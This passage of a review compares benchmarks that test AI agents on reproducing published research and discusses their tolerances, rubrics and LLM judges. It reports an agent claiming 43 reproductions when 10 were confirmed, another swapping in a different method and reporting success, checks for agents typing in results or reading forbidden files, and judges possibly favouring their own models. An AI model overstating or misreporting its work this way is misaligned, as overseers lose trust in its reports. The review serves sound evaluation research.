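Despite this uncertainty, the Reimplement tier has a lower rate than Retrain and Run. Its highest rate is 21.2%, while the lowest rates are 22.0% for Retrain and 22.8% for Run. Whether Run or Retrain ranks higher depends entirely on how one treats the faithful misses. Among the agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did competent work on between 27 and 53 of the 100 papers, Muse Spark 1.2 on 23 to 50, Qwen3.6-27B on 13 to 29 and MiniMax-M2.7 on 10 to 17. MiniMax-M2.7 therefore ranks below DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 throughout these ranges, but those two leaders can't be ranked against each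 other.

Hardware is a plausible cause of some misses. The benchmark ran on machines with Arm processors. Several common software packages have no ready-made version for these processors, so agents had to build or replace them. Salunkhe and colleagues describe two of the 76 runs in detail, but hardware is not the obvious explanation for either.

In one reproduction, MiniMax-M2.7 trained a model with SemCoT, a method for compressing a language model's reasoning, and the trained model solved 39% of a set of arithmetic word problems. The published figure is about 46%, so a 5% tolerance allows 43.7% to 48.3%. The paper describes a test set of 300 problems, but the released file has 200. If those are a random selection from the 300, accuracy on them would typically differ from accuracy on the full set by about 2 percentage points, and roughly a quarter of perfect reproductions would miss the tolerance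 for this reason alone. The 7-point gap is more than three times the typical difference, so most of it must come from something else, such as the seed, an unstated setting or a mistake by the agent.

One or two more runs would have helped to tell these apart, and the agent had used only 1 of its 32 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI). It considered another run but decided to report the 39%.

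The other run has a clearer explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was testing whether a training method called Default MoE beats a baseline, but a time limit the agent had set stopped the baseline after 205 training steps, so the two could not be compared fairly. A language model labeled how each run failed, and it classed this run as faithful, although the judge gave it only 4 out of 10. At least one of the 76 therefore probably should not count as noise.

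### Errors outside the 76

The true rate of competent work would fall between 18% and 37% only if the other 251 failures were all the agents' fault and the 73 successes were all genuine, and neither is certain.

One counterexample is the object detector CQ-DINO, which has a published precision of 46.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the released model and got the same figure. The judge scored the run 4 out of 10 because the settings recorded for this target describe training the model for 24 rounds. The agent had never seen those settings, and its instructions were to evaluate a released model, not retrain it, whenever that evaluation was the paper's headline result. Salunkhe and colleagues had estimated that the target needed 0.64 H100-hours, which seems about right for an evaluation but too little for a full training run. The failure does not seem to be the agent's, but the run is counted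 among the 46 labelled as the wrong experiment.

When a reproduction fails in the Reimplement tier, the paper may be at fault. Muse Spark 1.2 implemented one paper's rule for updating a model during training literally, and accuracy after two rounds was 11.8%, barely above chance for a test with ten categories. The agent then switched to a standard rule, which reached 83.3%, and reported a successful reproduction. The judge gave it zero, which was reasonable because the agent no longer used the paper's method. But nobody knows why the literal rule failed. The agent may have misread it, or the paper may leave out something the rule needs, such as the step size.

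Gaps also arise when authors release material that contradicts their paper. In 38 runs, agents measured the wrong released item, for example a different version of the trained model. For seven papers, the released description or configuration file gives a different setting from the paper. An agent that follows the file fails, although a person could easily make the same choice.

A confirmed success can be doubtful too. LayerNorm Scaling is a design change meant to lower a language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The published perplexity is 26.73 without the change and 25.76 with it. In the released code, a mismatch between upper-case and lower-case letters switched the change off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed the mismatch and got 25.07 without the change and 24.93 with it. The run passed with a score of 8 because 24.93 is within 5% of 25.76.

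But the improvement had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14, which the judge attributed to the use of a single seed. The tolerance range of 24.5 to 27.0 includes both of the agent's results and both published ones. An agent that overlooked the bug and trained the model without the change could also have scored within this range, and only the provenance check would have kept it from passing. When the tolerance is wider than the effect a paper claims, matching the number is weak evidence for the claim.

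### Running the authors' code on the same computers

A control experiment could settle many of these cases by running the authors' code several times, with the right settings, on the cluster that the agents used. These runs would measure the noise floor on that cluster, and the prediction interval from CORE-Bench would turn it into a tolerance.

In an invented example, a paper reports 80% accuracy and the tolerance is 76% to 84%. Five control runs of the authors' code average 74% with a standard deviation of 1 point. With five runs, the prediction interval extends about 3 standard deviations to each side, so a sixth correct run should fall between 71% and 77%. An agent that gets 73% misses the tolerance but matches what the code produces on these machines, so the cause is the toolchain or an error in the published value. An agent that gets 68% has probably made a mistake or chosen different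 settings. If the control runs had averaged 80%, a score of 73% would fall outside the interval too.

Such a control would replace the fixed 5% with a tolerance that suits each paper. In one successful RECLAIM run, Muse Spark 1.2 trained TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, with five seeds. The precision was between 98.88% and 98.92%, and the published value is 98.89%. The prediction interval from these five runs extends 0.05 percentage points to each side, whereas 5% of the published value is 4.9 points. The fixed tolerance is about a hundred times as wide as that interval, so it would miss a small mistake in reproducing this paper, while in the SemCoT case it may be too narrow for a correct run.

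The computing for such a control would be affordable. Of the 76 faithful misses, 61 are in the Run and Retrain tiers, where the authors' code exists. By Salunkhe and colleagues' estimates, running the target experiment once for every paper in these tiers takes about 524 H100-hours. Five runs each would take about 2,600 hours and cost roughly $5,200 at their price of $2 an hour. The agents' runs cost $4,835 in total. The 15 misses in the Reimplement tier would take more work to resolve, because a person would first have to write the code. Salunkhe and colleagues decided against human reproductions because of the labour and the difficulty of confirming with every paper's authors what they had intended.

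Most papers compare their method with a baseline, so an agent can often check its work with less effort by reproducing the baseline first. On one Reimplement paper, MiniMax-M2.7 reached an accuracy of 40.8% against a target of 65.9%. Its version of the baseline reached 54.2%, while the published baseline is 61.4%. This 7-point shortfall was present before the agent added the new method, so it should have looked for a problem in its data or training set-up. Instead, it kept building on the faulty baseline. In 63 of the 400 pairings, the agent wrote its own version of all or part of a method without checking any stage against the paper's numbers. This was the most common agent error in the study. The agents had computing time left, since their unsuccessful attempts used 29% of the allowance on average.

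### Repeated runs and the agent's own verdict

A control measures how much the experiment varies, but the agent varies too, and RECLAIM's one attempt per paper is too few to measure by how much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads Muse Spark 1.2 overall by 27% to 23%. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus saw a gap of about that size between runs of a single agent, and Salunkhe and colleagues cite their study as a reason not to rank agents this close. Differences within a tier are even less certain. Muse Spark 1.2's lead in the Reimplement tier, 15% to 12%, is a difference of one paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 41% in the Run tier to 12% in Reimplement is statistically significant, but its fall from 41% to 27% in Retrain is not.

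Repeating a run with everything else fixed can understate how much scores vary. When Nadgir and colleagues repeated CORE-Bench five times with each of five agents, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of the Codex scaffold than with a later one. The later version made the agent stop sooner, after about two-thirds as many commands.

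The agents' own judgement is a poor substitute for these checks. In the repeated CORE-Bench runs, agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In RECLAIM, MiniMax-M2.7 overstated its success, claiming 43 reproductions when the judge confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash understated its success, claiming 19 when the judge confirmed 27.

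Wrong verdicts matter most when an agent concludes that a published result is false, because the mistake may be the agent's own. In the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, agents tried to reproduce papers from another large machine-learning conference. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers told their LLM judge not to trust the verdict in an agent's logbook, and they rechecked every claimed falsification themselves. Rechecking falsifications protects authors from false accusations, but it can't catch an agent that wrongly confirms a result.

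## Tolerances, rubrics and instructions agreed before the test

RECLAIM fixes its target for each paper before an agent starts, but its default tolerance of 5% does not depend on what the paper measures. The original researchers should have a better idea of how close a correct reproduction would come, and they know which details their paper leaves out. Several benchmarks use the knowledge of these researchers, or of other specialists, to decide in advance what counts as success.

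### Tolerances set by the papers' authors

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turns 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most written by an author of the paper. The agent gets the data, the paper with its results blanked out, and instructions for each task. It has up to six hours to write its own analysis and may not download the original code. It passes a task only if every number it returns is within the tolerance the paper's author supplied.

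Each task's tolerance is supposed to match the variation between equally correct analyses, such as that caused by random sampling or numerical effects, but nobody had to measure that variation. In the guide for *ResearchBench*, an earlier version of the benchmark, contributors are asked to give a tolerance in the same format as the answer, and may use zero if the answer must be exact. They aren't asked to repeat their analysis to see how much the result changes. Ye and colleagues later added 58 tasks from 11 more papers. A language model proposed the tolerances for these tasks, with instructions to choose a smaller one when in doubt, and specialists then reviewed the tasks.

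One of the original tasks concerns gas streaming out of the galaxy J080427. The agent has to calculate six properties of this wind from the galaxy's spectrum. The last four are logarithms, so a tolerance of 1 allows an error of up to a factor of ten in either direction.

| Property | Reference result | Tolerance | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity (km/s) | 700 | 200 | 500 to 900 |
| Extent (kiloparsecs) | 5 | 2 | 3 to 7 |
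| Electron density (log, per cm³) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 16 to 160 per cm³ |
| Mass of gas (log, solar masses) | 8.28 | 1.5 | 6 million to 6 billion solar masses |
| Mass lost per year (log, solar masses) | 1.44 | 0.5 | 9 to 87 solar masses |
| Kinetic power (log, erg/s) | 42.64 | 1 | 4 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>43</sup> erg/s |

The range of 6 million to 6 billion allows the mass of the gas to be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction. The mass lost per year is the mass of the gas times its velocity, divided by its extent, and the reference results fit this formula. An agent that uses the formula and gets the velocity, the extent and the yearly loss within their tolerances can be wrong about the mass by a factor of 7 at most, so the mass tolerance can never decide whether it passes. The same is true of the tolerance for the kinetic power. The six tolerances look more like separate judgements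 of how uncertain each quantity is than like a spread measured by repeating the analysis.

Other tolerances are too tight. Abacus is a program that simulates gravity among large numbers of particles, and one task is to reproduce its typical error on a regular grid. The reference result is 4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> with a tolerance of 10%, so the accepted range starts at 3.6 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. But that result is printed to one significant figure, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. If it were 3.55 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, a perfect reproduction would fail.

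Two more Abacus tasks require almost the same quantity, the program's median error for 65,536 randomly placed particles. Their reference results are 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and 1.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, each with a tolerance of 0.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. An answer of 1.05 × 10<sup>-5</sup> passes the first and fails the second. Only one set of instructions specifies calculating the program's forces in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits.

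### What the astrophysicists saw in the logs

The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%, but its score rose to 39% when only the best of its attempts counted. All seven models date from 2025, so the scores are little guide to current agents, though the variation between attempts is still relevant. Christine Ye, who led the project, offers one explanation for that variation in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025). The tasks for one paper often build on each other, so an early mistake spoils nearly everything that follows and lowers the score several times.

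Ye and colleagues also checked for guessing by making models answer without running any code, and the models got at most 8.3% right. Blanking out the paper's results was essential, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46% with the results left in and 19% without them.

Ten of the papers' authors read the logs of three agents that had worked on the authors' own research, and rated how well each agent understood the task from 1 to 5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 4.26, o3 3.25 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.08. All three scored lower on execution than on understanding, with averages between 2.81 and 3.39. Despite the average ratings for understanding, *ResearchBench* (2025) reports that nearly a quarter of the agents' attempts showed a serious misunderstanding of the main objective. Authors with several papers in the benchmark reviewed the one on which agents had scored highest, so the ratings may be somewhat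 inflated.

These reviews can identify what caused a failure, whereas a tolerance can only detect it. In the J080427 tasks, the agent first has to separate each line in the spectrum into a narrow component and a broad one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this reasonably well, but in the next task it ignored an explicit instruction to reuse those fits. It fitted a single component instead and recorded that there was no broad one. Its final figures for the wind mixed properties of the two components. The instructions were clear, so this was the agent's error.

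The o3 agent made a different kind of mistake on a paper about calibrating a radio receiver. It used the wrong formula to score statistical models of increasing complexity, although the paper prints the right one. The models' scores still rose quickly to a peak and then fell slowly as the models became too complex, much as they should, but the peak was in the wrong place. The reviewer thought the agent had captured the spirit of the task, but the agent received no credit for that in its numerical score.

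A rubric could have given partial credit. Ye explains that the team decided against rubrics because it had deliberately chosen papers whose main result was an exact value. For subtler mistakes, she thought it more informative to have specialists read the logs. A rubric would have been a middle option between checking the value and reading the logs, and the team found it hard to justify the cost of writing one and paying for an LLM judge.

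### Rubrics written with the authors

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) gives an agent one of 20 machine learning papers to rebuild without the authors' code. The designers wrote a rubric for each paper with that paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree that divides the paper into its main contributions, then into smaller parts, and finally into single requirements that a judge can mark as met or not met. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements.

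Each part of the tree has a weight based on its importance relative to the parts beside it, regardless of difficulty. A part's score is the weighted average of the scores of the parts directly below it. Suppose an experiment counts for a quarter of the paper, its results for half of the experiment, and one table for a fifth of the results. The table is then worth 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5% of the total score.

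A numerical result therefore affects only a few of the marks. Some requirements are met if the code looks correct, others if it ran, and others if the output agrees with the paper. An agent that writes good code but never gets it to run can still score well on the first kind. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a version of the benchmark that grades only the code. The highest score for the full version in the summary of *PaperBench* is 21.0%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

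The agent also gets a list of clarifications that fill in details missing from the paper. This is the most direct way to fix a specification gap, because the people who made the original choice can say what it was. It works only for gaps that somebody notices before the test.

*PaperBench* also has an expert baseline for three of its papers. The best of three attempts by machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. Therefore, 100% is a poor standard for what a competent person could do in that time.

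### How far to trust the judge

Grading a single attempt can take a specialist tens of hours, so *PaperBench* uses an LLM judge. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human experts, which the designers consider good enough to stand in for a person. Salunkhe and colleagues measured a similar 0.82 for RECLAIM's judge, although it assessed whole reproductions rather than single requirements.

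With hundreds of requirements per paper, one might expect the judge's mistakes to cancel out. They do so only partly. Take an invented rubric with 400 equally weighted requirements and a submission that deserves 20%. If the judge gets a random 15% of its marks wrong, the expected score is

$$0.20 \times 0.85 + 0.80 \times 0.15 = 0.29$$

The standard deviation around this value is only 1.8 percentage points, so repeated grading would give consistent scores that are all about 9 points too high. The scores are too high because the submission has four times as many unmet requirements, which the judge can wrongly pass, as met ones, which it can wrongly fail. A submission that deserves 90% would get about 78% from the same judge. Random mistakes therefore push scores towards the middle. This may not change the order of two agents, but it matters a great deal if a benchmark has a pass mark near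 the top of the scale.

### A partial score of 59% and a full rate of 14%

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rubric to other sciences and gives it such a pass mark. Its 93 tasks cover 12 fields, including antennas, optical chips, chemistry, biology and robotics, and agents must use each field's specialist software. Wu and colleagues argue that a matching number is not enough evidence in these fields, because a simulation can run smoothly and give a plausible answer for the wrong physical system.

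For each task, a specialist selects a claim from a paper and writes a public description of the required configurations and outputs. The specialist also builds a private reproduction in the same software, to show that the task can be done, and writes a rubric, typically of 38 criteria. The agent can see the paper's numbers but not the rubric or its tolerances. When the agent finishes, the evaluator deletes all its output and reruns its code from scratch without network access. Only results from this second run count, which makes it hard to get credit for a copied number.

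If criterion *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and the submission gets a score *s<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 on it, the score for the task is

$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The *partial score* is the average of *R* over the 93 tasks. The *full rate* is the share of tasks on which *R* is above 0.9. GPT-6-Astra scored highest on both, with a partial score of 59.08% and a full rate of 13.98%, or 13 tasks. If it averaged 95% on those 13, it averaged about 53% on the 80 that fell short.

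The criteria fall into three stages, and most of the marks GPT-6-Astra lost were in the last. It scored 72.7% for modelling, 69.4% for execution and 52.8% for validation, which covers analysing the output and judging whether it supports the paper's claim. Comparing these figures with the overall scores suggests that validation carries about two-thirds of the weight, if the weights are similar across tasks. An agent with perfect modelling and execution would then need about 85% on validation to pass. Of the 930 attempts by the ten agents, 304 scored at least 80% on both earlier stages, but those 304 averaged 58% on validation and 53 of them passed.

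An agent can get substantial partial credit even when its central result is wrong. One task is to simulate an eight-element smartphone antenna. GPT-6-Astra scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 41.3%. Both ran the simulator properly and reproduced several secondary results, but neither reproduced the main result, which is how well four of the antenna's connections are matched to the circuit. In another task, on a device that couples light into an optical chip, GPT-6-Astra got full marks for execution even though one of its results was a coupling of only 0.0474.

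These marks help show where an agent got stuck, but 59% is not the share of papers an agent can reproduce. The full rate is closer to that share, but it depends on the 0.9 cut-off and on the judge. Suppose a submission meets all 38 equally weighted criteria in a rubric. If the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, the submission has a 12% chance of falling below the cut-off. If the judge's error rate is 10%, that rises to 54%.

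In *PaperBenchX*, programs check the criteria that can be tested directly, such as units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6-sol judges those that require scientific interpretation. The designers tested the grading with deliberately corrupted submissions, the kind of test climate modellers use, but the paper doesn't report an error rate for the judge. GPT-5.6-sol also took part in the benchmark and came fourth, so a comparison with human marks would have helped check whether it favours its own work.

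### Tasks that no agent completed

For 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent passed. The private reproductions are some evidence that the agents are at fault, because each proves that the experiment can run in the software provided. RECLAIM had no such control. But the private reproductions don't prove that the public description specifies every choice the rubric rewards. The specialist who made the private reproduction also wrote the rubric, and might consider an unstated choice obvious.

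Two other specialists reviewed each task for fairness but did not attempt it. An expert baseline would test fairness better. However, the designers already spent about ten hours of specialist work on each task, so a baseline for even a sample would add noticeably to the cost.

Average partial scores varied greatly by field, with 84% in materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters. Materials scientists have spent years getting their programs to produce matching results, which may have made their papers easier to reproduce. But there are only four materials tasks and five filter tasks, and the materials tasks may simply be easier.

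### Prescribing the method

A rubric can list several acceptable methods, but a judge has to recognise them. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, wanted to avoid the ambiguity of rubrics and compare files automatically. But an agent that chose another valid method could then produce a different file and get a low score, so they put the method in the instructions.

The benchmark has 20 tasks based on published biology studies. The agent gets raw data, 67 gigabytes on average, and has to produce 4 to 14 files, such as a table of the genes whose activity differs between two groups. The instructions name the tools, settings, comparisons and data-filtering rules to use. In one task, the agent studies how losing the gene *tcer-1* affects worms. It has to analyse two kinds of RNA separately, then combine the results to find genes whose regulation changed in both.

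A program compares each file with the published one. It checks whether the rows and columns are the same and, for numerical data, calculates Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. For published values *x* and agent values *y*, this is

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

where *s<sub>xy</sub>* is the covariance, *s<sub>x</sub>*² and *s<sub>y</sub>*² are the variances, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when the two sets of values differ in scale. If every agent value is exactly double the published one, the ordinary correlation is 1, but *ρ<sub>c</sub>* is at most 0.8, and it is 0.67 if the average of the published values equals their standard deviation. A different choice of normalisation could therefore sink a file that is otherwise perfect, which helps to explain why the designers prescribed so much.

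The program multiplies the separate scores for a file, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.80. A file with three scores of 0.92 fails, because the product is 0.78. A task's score is the share of its files that pass.

### Where the 0.80 comes from

Koch and colleagues based the pass mark on the judgment of specialist biologists, which is better than picking a round number. The biologists rated 25 files produced by one model, GLM 5.2, on a scale of 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more meant that any differences left the main biological interpretation intact. Files rated 4 or more had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark.

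But the average score of the acceptable files is a strange choice for a minimum, because unless they all scored exactly 0.80, some scored less and would fail. If their scores were spread evenly around the average, half would fail. A lower pass mark would accept more of these files but might also pass some that the specialists rejected. With only 25 ratings, it is hard to choose the best pass mark.

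GPT 5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models, with 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.47, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.46 each. Koch and colleagues interpret the top score as 48% of files having the same biological meaning as the originals. The true share could be higher, because the pass mark probably rejects some files that specialists would accept.

Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41 and came seventh, largely because it used the wrong format in three tasks. In one, it replaced the required column names with its own, and the program treated the columns as missing. Without those three tasks, it would have come second with 0.455, just behind GPT 5.6 Sol's 0.458. The instructions were explicit, so these were the agent's mistakes, but we learn little from them about its ability to analyse biological data.

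On average, 30% of the files derived directly from the raw data passed, compared with 44% of those one step later and 24% of those beyond that. Koch and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over long chains of analysis, which may explain the 24% but not the 30%. Perhaps a difference in scale lowers the score of a table of raw counts but largely disappears when the next step compares two groups. If so, the strict comparison fails some files for differences that have little effect on the conclusions.

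### The gaps that instructions leave

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that prescribing the method limits what the benchmark can measure. A high score shows that an agent can carry out a specified analysis, which is what they set out to test. They have in mind a scientist who chooses the question and the general method and leaves the work to the agent. The score is much weaker evidence that the agent could work from an ordinary paper, where it would have to notice what is missing and find a sensible way to fill the gap.

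Running the same tasks without the prescribed method would show how much that method helps, but biologists would have to assess the resulting files because the automatic comparison penalises valid alternatives.

Even detailed instructions leave some choices open, and Koch and colleagues note that the benchmark inherits errors and incomplete methods from its source papers. The agent has to choose a reasonable default for anything unspecified and document it. The program that compares the files does not use this documentation, so a well-reasoned default that differs from the original researchers' choice can lower the score as much as a careless one.

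## Social science results rebuilt from the methods text

The designers of BixBench3 wrote the method into the instructions because published papers leave too much open. Kohler and colleagues instead gave agents the original data from 48 social-science papers and only the method details in each paper, then compared the agents' tables with the published ones. They also had the authors' code for every paper, so when an agent's number didn't match the published one, they could look up the choice the authors had made.

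The papers come from the Institute for Replication's database, where 59 of 109 had reproduced perfectly when people reran the code. Five of those 59 lacked enough data and six had no tables that software could extract, which left 29 papers in economics and 19 in political science. Their tables contain 14,214 numbers, including 5,149 regression coefficients.

People had already reproduced the published numbers with the original code, so misprints should explain few of the agents' misses. Kohler and colleagues trace a substantial share of the misses to packages that contain only part of the data. Software differences could also cause some misses, since the agents had to use Python, while most of the original code is in Stata or R and none of the packages is in Python.

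### What the agents get

Kohler and colleagues' process has four steps. In the first, a language model reads the paper and describes its methods but none of its results. The description covers where the data come from, which observations to drop, how to construct each variable, and the regression behind each column of each table. In another request, a model copies the paper's tables and blanks out the numbers and significance stars, leaving templates for the agent to fill in. In a third, a model selects the data files, preferring the least processed version in the authors' package.

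Results are harder to reproduce from raw data. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on 67 human teams that checked articles from one psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. Most of the difficulty was in cleaning the data and building the sample. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner likewise found that research teams agreed more closely when they had less freedom in these steps.

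In the second step, the agent gets the description, the templates and the data, and writes a Python script for each table. The agent may make reasonable assumptions where the description is incomplete, and should note them in comments. It isn't allowed to see the paper, the results or the authors' code.

Those files were on the same computer, though, so Kohler and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden file paths. They also asked a language model to check the scripts for results that were typed in instead of calculated. The model classed 293 of 335 runs as clean. The other 42 had lower grades on average, so if agents did type in numbers, it doesn't seem to have helped them.

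The third step compares the agent's tables with the published ones automatically, and the fourth looks for the cause of each mismatch.

### Grades for numbers, tables and papers

An agent gets an A for a number within 2% of the published one, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%. An E means a larger difference or the wrong sign, and an F means the number is missing. For published values very close to zero, where percentages are unstable, the bands use absolute differences.

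A table's grade is the average over its numbers, with an A worth 5 points and an E worth 1. An average from 3.5 up to 4.5 is a B. This is lenient, since a table with seven perfect numbers and three with the wrong sign averages 3.8 and gets a B. Missing numbers are left out of the average, so a half-empty table can get an A. Between 66% and 90% of the cells had a usable number, depending on the agent, and counting the missing ones changes which agent ranks first at the paper level.

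Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. Depending on the combination, 75% to 91% of the coefficients that the agents produced had the right sign. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, produced over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 original standard errors of the published value, and the worst produced more than half within that range. The strongest agents matched more than 40% of the coefficients exactly after rounding, but no agent got an A on more than about a quarter of the tables.

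GPT-5.4 also had the lowest sign agreement, 75%, when it ran in a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. The best combination used the same model, descriptions and data, so gaps in the papers can't explain the 16-point difference on their own. The comparison is slightly unfair because each combination left different coefficients blank.

Effort may be part of the explanation. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode issued more than twice as many commands as the other combinations, and many of the extra commands read files. Across all the agents, twice as much generated text went with a grade 0.17 points higher on the same paper. Within a single agent, the difference was 0.10 points and could be due to chance.

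### What 1.96 standard errors allows

A standard error describes variation between samples, but an agent that applies the same method to the same data should get almost exactly the same coefficient.

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an automated workflow to rerun authors' code from 92 studies. It succeeded for 87% of them, and the failures came from incomplete packages, not unstable computation. The noise floor for regressions like these is therefore probably close to zero.

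A rough calculation shows how much room 1.96 standard errors leaves. Suppose an agent accidentally drops a random share *f* of the observations. In an ordinary regression, the coefficient then typically moves by

$$\text{SE}\times\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

where SE is the original standard error. Losing 10% of the observations moves it by a third of a standard error. Losing half moves it by one standard error, and a shift of that typical size stays within the limit of 1.96 about 95% of the time. An agent could lose a random half of the people in a survey and still pass on nearly every coefficient.

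The limit is also much looser for some coefficients than for others. The largest percentage difference that passes is 196 divided by the absolute value of the coefficient's t statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error).

| t statistic of the published coefficient | Largest difference that passes | Letter grade at that difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 78% | E |
| 5 | 39% | C |
| 10 | 20% | B |
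| 100 | 2% | A |

A coefficient that is barely statistically significant has a t statistic of about 2. An agent would pass whether it found almost no effect or one almost twice as large as the published effect. If the published coefficient is not significant, some estimates with the opposite sign would also pass.

Using the standard error is still defensible because a difference smaller than a study's own uncertainty seldom changes what a sensible reader would conclude. The 80% is therefore a fair measure of how often the best agent roughly recovers the published finding, but it is poor evidence that the agent did the same analysis. The 40% that match exactly is better evidence of that, though it may be slightly low because Stata and Python can disagree in the last decimal place.

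Some correct analyses also miss the limit by a lot. Kohler and colleagues looked informally at the largest misses and found that most came from mismatched units. For example, a paper may report dollars when its data are in cents, which puts the agent's coefficient off by a factor of 100. One line of code fixes this, and such a miss is little evidence of whether the agent understood the statistics.

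### Finding where the information was lost

To explain a mismatch, GPT-5.4 finds the relevant lines in the authors' code and the agent's code and describes how they differ. It then compares the authors' code with the paper, the paper with the methods description, and the description with the agent's code, in that order.

Kohler and colleagues call a mismatch an *original error* if the paper omits or contradicts something in the authors' code, an *extractor error* if the paper has the detail but the description omits it, and an *agent error* if the description has the detail but the agent didn't follow it. Two other categories cover missing data and unknown causes.

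Original errors were the largest category, followed by agent errors. The name "original error" is slightly misleading, because a paper can leave out a detail and still have a correct result.

One rule in the judge's instructions settles many of these cases. If the description doesn't mention a detail, an agent's reasonable choice never counts as an agent error. This protects agents from blame for details that nobody could guess. But it also excuses an agent that misses a convention every economist knows, so fewer failures count as agent errors than would under a stricter rule.

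The judge doesn't always apply the categories consistently. One paper estimates how much of an experimental effect passes through an intermediate variable, and all seven agents got its first table wrong. GLM-5 in OpenCode replaced the paper's estimator with a simple difference between treatment effects, and the judge attributed this to an omission in the paper. Claude Code also used a simple difference, but the judge decided that it had contradicted the paper's description.

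The two cases aren't identical, because Claude Code also reported two-sided p-values where the paper used one-sided ones. But both agents had the same description, so it's hard to see how it could have specified the estimator for one and not the other.

### Auditing the labels

Kohler and colleagues checked the judge's work on 53 differences from six tables. They confirmed that 49 were real, but confirmed the judge's stated cause for only 33 of those. Of the 13 differences the judge attributed to the agent, they confirmed the attribution for 11 and rejected it for two. Of the 29 it attributed to the paper, they confirmed the attribution for 19, rejected it for two and were unsure about eight.

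This makes sense, because it is harder to establish that the paper is at fault. One can show that an agent ignored an instruction by pointing to the instruction, but showing that a paper omits something requires searching all of it, including table notes and appendices, and deciding whether a vague phrase was specific enough.

The check was small, and the study's own authors did the reviewing, on four short papers they had deliberately chosen. Two reviewers agreed on only 13 of 27 verdicts about cause, which is no better than chance given how often each of them used each answer. Their Cohen's kappa was −0.05, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement arose because one reviewer answered "unsure" more often. Another measure, less sensitive to lopsided answers, gives 0.33. The same two reviewers agreed in 26 of 27 cases on the kind of difference,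 such as a wrong sample or a wrong estimator.

The comparison of judges used a larger set of 334 differences from nine papers. GPT-5.4 attributed 109 of them to the agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 149. The published percentages imply that Claude attributed 57 differences to the agent that GPT-5.4 did not, and that GPT-5.4 attributed 17 to the agent that Claude did not.

| Agent | Share blamed on the agent by GPT-5.4 | Share blamed on the agent by Claude Opus 4.6 |
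|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 23.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent | 35.9% | 53.8% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 39.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% | 68.2% |

The two judges agree on which agents have the lowest and highest shares but not on how high the shares are, so a statement such as "a third of the mismatches are the agents' fault" needs to name the judge.

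A judge might also favour models from its own company. Claude blamed every agent more than GPT-5.4 did, except Claude Code, but the exception amounts to one mismatch out of 44. Kohler and colleagues found no clear sign of favouritism by GPT-5.4, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. This is worth checking with newer judges, because when Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings about language models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, judges' preference for their own output was one of only three that had become stronger.

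Newer models are much better at noticing errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well language models detect errors in policy research. The best models missed one in six errors in February 2026, and by July one model missed only 1%. A better judge would probably find more of the differences between two programs, but it may not be much better at deciding who is responsible for them, since even the people who designed the categories often couldn't agree.

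### When two agents face the same omission

Kohler and colleagues give three examples in which a paper omits a detail and two agents fill the gap differently. In each, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode chose correctly and Claude Code did not.

| Missing detail | Claude Code | GPT-5.4 in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Code for "Democrat" | 100 (grade C) | 200 (grade B) |
| Codes for support for the Democrats | A1 and A2 (grade D) | A4 and A5 (grade B) |
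| Type of F-statistic | Default of a Python package (grade D) | Kleibergen-Paap (grade B) |

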